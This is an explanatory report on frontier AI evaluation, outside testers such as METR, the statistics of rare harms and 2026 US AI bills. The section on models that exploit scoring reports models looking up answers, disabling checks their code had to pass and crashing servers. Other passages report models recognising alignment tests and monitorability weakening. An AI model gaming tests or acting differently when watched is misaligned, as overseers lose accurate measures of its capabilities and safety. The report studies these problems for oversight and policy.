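Anthropic has let an outside organisation, METR, examine one of its release-related judgements in unusual detail. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered, among other things, the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people could manage. METR reviewed that part with access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15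 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This disagreement is about whether a model had reached a threshold that its own developer wrote. METR could dispute the developer's assessment only because Anthropic shared the evidence. For most thresholds at most companies, only the developer has assessed whether a model has reached them.

The public can't easily decide who is right. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and in METR's related report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the risk worse. METR was free to share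 its main conclusions and to say where Anthropic had removed something, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

A normal pre-release check is much less thorough. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few of its own tests. It relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and a staff interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

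METR did the work without pay, which removes one conflict of interest. But it would have had little time to find any mistake in Anthropic's 212 benchmark scores. An outside group named in a system card may have done anything from repeating all the tests to carefully reading the company's own results, so readers need to check what the group did.

### What developers do with ISO and NIST documents

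OpenAI takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI and in a consortium that NIST leads, and it helped found the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this work but doesn't report the result of any test under an ISO or NIST document. OpenAI calls its own Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. Its Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to particular legal duties.

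A company can help write a standard without following it. The finished text may also contain few requirements the company didn't expect, because the experts it sends to the committee can argue against those it would find difficult.

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, a project to turn general standards into criteria that an auditor can check. Other members include Google, Microsoft and Mastercard, according to the Linux Foundation, which hosts it. If an ISO standard requires a company to test a chatbot "appropriately", for example, Appia could specify which records an auditor should ask for and what they should show. This would help most with the third degree of adoption, confirmation by an outsider, which is difficult when the standard is vague. Appia would need to add thresholds, and its members would have to agree on them, before its criteria could be used to decide whether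 to release a system.

### Why developers keep their own tests

Developers' main technical argument is that a single fixed test would often give the wrong answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between tests that compare models, tests of how well safeguards hold up, and tests of the most a model can do. For the last kind, testers have to adapt the setup to each model, much as NAAIMES recommends for prompts.

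Test results depend heavily on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness kept the important parts of its earlier work. In the UK AISI study on budgets for cyber tasks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest limit. If a standard had fixed the harness and the token budget in 2025, tests that followed it in 2026 could easily have made a dangerous model look safe.

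OpenAI therefore wants future standards to require detailed reporting. Evaluators would disclose what they were trying to show, which model version and tools they used, how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked for problems such as the model recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI also asks people who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. This makes them less likely to underestimate a model, but it also gives the company some influence over how outsiders test its models.

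Flexibility is another common reason. Microsoft's framework defines thresholds in words because the company believes that the science of assessing these risks is still young and that the thresholds have to suit different models and situations. Confidentiality is also a reason, as Anthropic's redactions show. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims and protect against blind spots, so they supplement its own tests.

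Critics accept some of this but object to how much the developer controls. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that companies choose even their outside assessors. Brundage and several co-authors (January 2026) argued that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, food supply chains or company accounts.

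Financial auditors adapt their checks to each business, much as OpenAI wants evaluators to adapt their tests to each model. But the business being audited doesn't write the accounting rules or decide how large an error is acceptable. OpenAI's argument is convincing about test methods, but it isn't a reason for the developer to also set the threshold, choose the tester and decide what happens after a bad result.

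Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, paid for by frontier companies and started with help from the Frontier Model Forum, because charitable funding is unpredictable and too small. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and pay for their work. Under either arrangement, an evaluator that embarrassed one company would not lose its income, but it would still need that company's permission to test the next model unless a law guaranteed access.

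## Why the tests are not yet settled enough to decide a release

Evaluators have no agreed test result at which to stop a release, and a law guaranteeing them access to every new model would not give them one. Experts disagree about pass marks partly because they accept different levels of risk and partly for technical reasons. Two competent laboratories can get very different scores from the same model, and the worst harms may be too rare to appear in either laboratory's tests.

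### Tools, time and human comparisons

A model's score depends on its tools as well as the budget for each attempt, which greatly affected results in UK AISI's hacking tests. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, so it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Their performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST.

The lower score better measures what those models could work out for themselves. But internet access may make a hacking test more realistic, because real attackers have it. UK AISI gave its agents access for this reason in the tests where some of them acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and resumed most of its work. The new controls make the tests safer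 but may also make them less realistic.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it tries to get each model's best performance. METR first chooses suitable software for running the model on a small set of tasks. It then runs each task in a larger set six times and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A tester who skipped the first step would probably get a lower score for the same model.

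The result also depends on the people METR compares the model with, because METR normally uses the average time of those who finished a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at 20 hours might then have a true horizon of 9 or 46 hours.

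The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation.

### Models that exploit the scoring

CAISI built an AI tool to search the logs of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester set it up. A model may find information that gives away the solution, or satisfy the grading software without doing the intended work.

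| Benchmark | What models did | Logs in which cheating produced a success (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers to hacking challenges | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code they had to repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks that their code had to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

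Most of these figures are too small to matter much, but 4.8 percentage points could decide a release. If a rule set a limit of 50%, a model that properly solved 46% of the tasks could score above it. Two laboratories with the same logs could also reasonably disagree about whether to subtract those points. Crashing a server doesn't show that a model can break into it, but a crash would still be a serious problem for a hospital.

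Cheating on tests may become more common as models improve. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic wrote versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often.

Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in the tasks and telling models clearly what they may do. They also want testers who use the same benchmark to agree on which tools to allow. Without such an agreement, a model that keeps to the spirit of a task can score lower than an equally capable one that doesn't.

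### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. If a law had required extra safeguards at 24 hours, the test could not have shown whether this model needed them.

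METR then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. At that rate, the time horizon grows over a year by a factor of:

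2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

EN 18286 took a year to go from public enquiry to legal effect. If a standard with a fixed set of tasks took as long, its tasks could be much too short by the time companies had to use it.

Regulators who try to avoid this by writing a limit as a multiple of an older model's score would also run into difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that called for a new review after every tenfold increase would therefore require reviews after very unequal amounts of progress.

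Models also often recognise that they might be in a test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one pre-release model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

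### Why rare harms resist sampling

Suppose a chatbot has a probability *p* of giving a dangerous answer each time someone makes a certain kind of request. Testers make the request *n* times and get no dangerous answers. If the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which that chance equals 5%:

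(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05), or 2.996.

| Independent trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A chatbot that fails on 1 in 100,000 requests of a given kind would fail ten times a day if it received a million of them daily. It would also have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 trials, the size of China's main sample, without a failure. If testers see one failure, they need about 474,000 trials in total to support the claim that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

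Software can send 300,000 requests fairly quickly, but somebody has to grade the answers. At a minute per answer, each of the two chemists in the imaginary Method C would need 5,000 hours to grade them all, or well over two years of full-time work. An automatic grader would be faster, but if it missed half of the dangerous answers, testers would need twice as many trials.

Testing agents is slower still. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, so 300,000 would take most of a year at the same speed. METR doesn't report time horizons even at 99% reliability, which allows one failure in 100. Doing so would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

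**Independence.** Repeating the same questions is the cheapest way to get more trials, but the repeats are not independent. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who knew the result of the first run could therefore usually predict the second. A rough correction is:

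effective trials = *N* / (1 + (*r* − 1) × *ρ*)

*N* is the total number of trials, *r* is the number of runs per question, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same question. If testers asked Method C's 200 questions 1,500 times each, they would have 300,000 trials. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce these to the equivalent of about 2,000 independent trials, which can only rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 660.

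Real use violates the assumption more severely. People who want a dangerous answer keep rewording the request until something works, and may then share the wording with thousands of others, whose copies of the model have the same weakness. Users also ask for things no tester thought of, and an agent that makes a mistake early in a task may repeat it for hours.

### Doubts about independent evaluators

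Because the evidence is so uncertain, it matters who interprets it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier developers.

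Bak-Coleman thinks this kind of separation is not enough when an evaluator's money comes indirectly from investors in AI companies, and asks readers to imagine a charity that inspects oil companies while receiving money indirectly from their investors. METR's own policy is to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

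Bak-Coleman also argues that, even under the AEF-1 standard, evaluators' hopes of being invited back can influence what they write. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies.

Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers vary between prompts.

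Outside testers often have too little access to settle such questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also need to see a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it had API access to an early version and some information from Anthropic.

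Developers have begun to give outside assessors more access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Better access may not produce a clear answer. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

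It is also unclear how much companies act on what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of 179 findings (86%) that indicated a significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so.

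### How imperfect tests can still support a decision

A developer can base a release decision on a safety case rather than a single test. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases for their regulators.

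Suppose the imaginary chatbot company has a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a separate monitor that stops dangerous answers. It sends 1,000 dangerous requests to the filter, then tests the monitor on 1,000 dangerous answers. Neither misses any, so each probably fails less than 0.3% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same request is below:

0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009, or about 1 in 110,000

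The company has used 2,000 trials to support a claim that would otherwise have needed more than 300,000. But its confidence that both limits hold is only about 90%, and the argument depends heavily on the filter and the monitor failing independently. If the same disguised wording fools both, the combined failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. A poor safety case may be only a well-organised defence of a decision the company has already made. A good one states the independence assumption openly, so that a reviewer can look for wording that fools both systems.

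Wide margins can make up for some measurement error. Suppose a regulator thinks a model needs extra safeguards once its time horizon reaches 100 hours. Dividing by 2.3, in case METR's human testers are unrepresentative, gives 43 hours. If the regulator also wants six months' warning, it can divide again by 3.2, the factor by which horizons grow in six months at the current rate. It would then act at about 14 hours. Public models have already passed that level, so a margin this wide would restrict products that people use today.

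Developers can also repeat their tests, with new questions, whenever they change a model or give it new tools. After release, they can learn from real use. If the chatbot company first opened its product to 1% of its users, and those users together made 10,000 requests a day, it would have 300,000 real cases within a month.

Monitoring works best for harms that the company can detect and reverse. The company can't count failures that its monitoring doesn't detect, and AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. With biological weapons, even the first failure could be a disaster. Monitoring is also of little use for open models, because people can run them on their own computers.

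### Where experts come closest to agreement

Testers can usually agree on what counts as success when software can check the answer, such as whether a repaired program passes a set of tests, though they still have to look for cheating. Agreement is much harder for tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result depends on the staff's opinion of what makes an evaluation good, and another laboratory might have accepted a few.

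Comparisons between models are also more dependable than absolute scores, if testers treat the models alike. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves changed a lot. Testers can therefore judge whether a new model is more capable than the last one more reliably than they can judge whether it has reached a particular limit.

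Tests of whether a model will deceive people or exceed its authority are probably the least settled. The behaviour may be rare, graders may disagree about what counts as deception, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

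## Laws and bills that rely on standards still to be written

Lawmakers are writing rules for frontier models before testers have agreed on how to measure the risks. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. American lawmakers have mostly avoided tying their rules to a standards committee. If one of their rules takes effect before there is an agreed test, the developer usually relies on its own, although some bills would let a private verifier or a government official decide instead.

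California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. Congress has not passed any of the federal bills, and any still pending when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### State laws that let the developer choose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The framework must describe how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. SB 53 doesn't name a test or set a threshold, so it could take effect without either.

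On the law's first day, a company had to publish something but could largely decide what. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that a company can comply with a document that covers every required topic but says little about how the company handles risk. Its example is xAI, whose framework describes the company's practices only briefly and in general terms.

The law may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because they have to follow what they publish. If the imaginary chatbot company promises to withhold any model that scores above 1.5 on Method C, California can enforce that limit, but it can enforce little if the company only promises to consider the score carefully.

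New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same transparency requirements. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write rules that could force companies to publish more detailed frameworks. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could do this as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department.

Illinois's law adds outside audits and requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI safety has no auditing standards comparable to those for company accounts. The developer also pays its auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He blames this on the state's limited capacity and considers the audit provisions themselves well designed.

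CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. These laws mostly require companies to do what the leading developers already did, which helps explain why the laws don't need an agreed standard. SB 53 is useful because it stops companies that already had good frameworks from quietly dropping them, but it doesn't give those companies a new test to pass.

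A law that relies on accepted practice can improve without an amendment. Once ISO finishes its red-teaming document, for example, California officials could reasonably expect a company's framework to explain how the company uses it. But the largest developers also supply much of the practice that becomes accepted, so they partly write the standards that apply to them. The law's effect will depend largely on how strictly officials read the frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

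### Licensed verifiers in the federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft came out within weeks of the Illinois bill and the White House's executive order on AI security.

Under the draft, CAISI would license private auditors called independent verification organisations. The auditors would assess whether a large developer's framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. CAISI's funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

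Bullock called this the best federal proposal yet but found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for denying the auditor access to records, but a company that met both requirements might not have to act on the auditor's advice. Bullock also opposed passing the draft unchanged because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

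Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It gave the licensing and rule-writing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and narrowed the override of state law to catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office cites the three states' frontier laws as examples of the laws the override clause targeted.

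The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also contains no test. Each verifier applying for a licence proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. The first testing standards under the bill would therefore be private documents approved by an official. Two verifiers could use different tests, and a developer could hire the one it expected to be more lenient. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments, due 180 days after the bill becomes law, could limit this if they are strict.

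Only "very large" developers need a verifier. Their duty to hire one starts as follows:

start of duty = the later of (first licence + 1 year) and (developer becomes very large + 90 days)

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first verifier on 1 December 2027, developers that already qualified would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. The verifier would have to report at least every six months, so the first report might not arrive until June 2029, more than two years after the bill became law.

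If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the duty in H.R. 9925 would never start. The European Commission's original proposal for high-risk AI also tied the start of its duties to an official decision, but it set a latest start date. Adding one to H.R. 9925 would prevent a slow or unwilling official from delaying this part of the law indefinitely.

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan later published a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. The revision still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte had not formally joined it by 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*).

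### One model's route through H.R. 9925

Suppose the chatbot company has grown very large by the bill's definition. Over the past three years it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. It has just used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and all the duties in the July text have taken effect.

| Step | What the bill settles | What somebody else has to write |
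|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | The topics it must cover | Minimum requirements, in regulations; the company's own thresholds |
| Test the model | The size of a catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The tests, and how likely the catastrophe has to be |
| Pass through the yearly audit | An outsider checks whether the company followed its own framework | The "generally accepted" auditing practices the auditor must use |
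| Work with the verifier | The model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | Licensing rules, the verifier's methods, and a way to measure benefits |
| Release the model | The company publishes a report that includes its risk assessments | Nothing, because the company doesn't need approval |
| Change the model later | A "substantial modification" requires a new report | The criteria for "substantial" |

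The company also has to register with the Under Secretary, but the form covers its owners, offices and contacts, not test results.

The verifier's job is the hardest to define. It has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill doesn't give a formula, but a simple reading would be:

*B* > *p* × *H*

*B* is the yearly benefit, *p* is the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and *H* is the harm it would do. If the model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model is acceptable at any probability below 2%. One competent verifier could put the probability at 0.5% and approve the company's safeguards while another put it at 4% and rejected them, because tests are poor at measuring the probability of such rare events.

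On this reading, a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster passes easily, though many people would not accept it. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to weigh deaths against money. A verifier that had to settle these questions would be making a political decision with little guidance.

The company must publish its report before or when it deploys the model, and the report can describe bad results. After the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The company doesn't have to wait for this opinion before releasing the model.

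H.R. 9925 has penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not responding to its report, but no separate penalty for an unacceptable level of risk. A company could break the law by ignoring its own framework, but if the framework allowed the release, the company could launch the model against the verifier's advice. The government would then need to show an imminent catastrophic risk to stop the release. The July bill therefore narrows the gap that Bullock found in the June draft but does not close it.

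A verifier could lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This should make verifiers careful, but it also gives them a reason to recommend more than they think necessary. Injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, so its main risk would be losing the licence.

The bill covers internal deployment as well as release, but its definition of a frontier model uses a threshold of 10^26 training calculations, which the Under Secretary can raise but not lower. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with fewer calculations, the bill would not cover those models.

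### Powers to block a model

H.R. 9925 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Before preparing a technical assessment, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

The Secretary can use this power without an agreed test. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department "has published methods bearing on the finding". The department therefore has less work to do before blocking a model if it publishes no methods, which is an unfortunate incentive in a law meant to encourage better evaluation. Requiring the Secretary to explain the method used in each order would remove that incentive.

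The bill limits this discretion. The developer can ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide and must show adequate evidence for the order. A court can review a final order. Such an order would also be the only way the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to withdraw a model on those grounds, as they did with Anthropic's models in June, would have to give written reasons instead of relying on export controls.

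Anthropic has circulated a narrower version, a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. Anthropic said the draft represented the Advanced AI Framework it had been promoting since June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its contents. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

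The numbers are the same as in H.R. 9925, but the bill covers more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons and models that commit theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

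Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A narrow power has advantages for a developer that lost its main product for 19 days without warning, and for its customers. However, "imminent" is hard to prove when evaluators disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all. If officials had to prove it with tests that nobody accepts, they could rarely use the power.

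Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Officials deciding whether to block training might have no finished model to test, so they would have to rely even more on forecasts. The proposals are not yet binding.

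In September, negotiators were working on a draft Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking those steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

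Such a duty can take effect without a standard, because officials or judges decide afterwards what was reasonable. Voluntary documents would probably become more important as a result. A company that had followed NIST's guidance closely could use that as evidence of care, while one that had ignored it would have to explain why. But until officials or judges had decided a few cases, nobody could say with confidence how much testing was enough.

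The talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, released her own principles for legislation, which include a testing role for the federal government. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) describes them as a framework, which is an earlier stage than a bill.

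### Government standards and licences

Two newer bills would give the government a larger role before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the first, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. A discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The government would set safety standards that models must meet, and the Commerce Secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

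The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or require a set level of human oversight. To enforce the limit on capability gains, CAISI would need a measure of capability that works on the strongest models, where current tests are least reliable.

Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which gives the government time to write its standards. Hashim and colleagues call this a "very, very long wait". At the recent rate, the time horizons that METR measures would grow 32-fold by then, so the government would have to keep revising its tests before they had any legal effect. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, providing some protection during the first 18 months.

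Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing depends on a usable test more than other kinds of rules do, because officials must approve or refuse each model even if no test has been agreed. They may refuse because a bad approval is more embarrassing than a delay, and developers would then have to wait for the standard to be written. They could also approve everything to avoid holding up the industry. Even a crude interim standard would make both outcomes less likely and give a rejected company something specific to challenge.

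### Deadlines and waiting periods

OpenAI's 2026 proposal addresses the risk of a stalled release by giving evaluators a deadline. Evaluation would be mandatory, but the developer could release its model once the deadline passed. American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, then may go ahead if officials haven't intervened. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information.

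A deadline is weak because it gives an unfinished test the same effect as a good result. Suppose evaluators have 45 days to test each model, need all 45, and can test two models at once. If four developers submit models in the same week, the evaluators have to halve the time they spend on each or leave two untested. All four companies could still release their models without anyone having to conclude that they were safe.

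A developer could also use up the review period by answering questions slowly. Lawmakers could prevent this by starting the period only when the evaluators have everything they need, and pausing it whenever the company withholds something. They could also allow one extension for a specific reason, such as a test result that two laboratories can't reproduce. With these changes, a deadline would still protect companies from an office that never decides, and it would give Congress a visible reason to hire enough evaluators.

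A waiting period applies whatever the evaluators find, so it doesn't need a pass mark, and disagreement about thresholds can't delay it. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. Someone would still have to define "much stronger", but comparing models is easier than setting a fixed limit.

A company's staff and outside evaluators could look for problems during the wait. At the rate METR measured, time horizons grow about 1.5-fold in 60 days and 1.8-fold in 90, so even a short wait could noticeably slow a company that would otherwise use each model immediately.

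The drawback of a fixed wait is that it applies equally to safe and dangerous models. It also ends on schedule even if the evaluators find something alarming on the last day. Amodei sensibly combines it with a power to block training, because a waiting period only provides time and somebody still has to be able to act.

| Design | Example | What happens if there is no agreed test on the first day | Main risk | Status in early December 2026 |
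|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds | An empty rule | Enacted |
| Licensed verifier | H.R. 9925 | Officials write rules, and the verifier's work waits for the first licence | Private standards, and advice that a developer can ignore | July bill not passed; revised version published |
| Emergency power | Anthropic's draft | Officials decide whether a risk is imminent | Arbitrary or unusable discretion | Circulated to lawmakers |
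| Duty of care | Senate draft | Officials or courts decide what was reasonable | Companies can't tell how much testing is enough | Talks stalled in September |
| Government standards | SAFE AI Act | Most measures wait 18 months | Outdated tests | Discussion draft |
| Licence | MONITOR Act | Officials still have to approve or refuse | A stalled release | Bill not passed |
| Deadline | OpenAI's proposal | The developer may release when time runs out | Untested models | Proposal |
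| Waiting period | Amodei's proposal | The wait applies anyway | Delay without a decision | Proposal |

### Who should write the tests

Many campaign groups want the government to set the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, ask Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They cite the summer's incidents and argue that voluntary promises limit companies only as much as the companies choose. They also want independent audits to be mandatory and states to be free to pass stricter rules than federal law.

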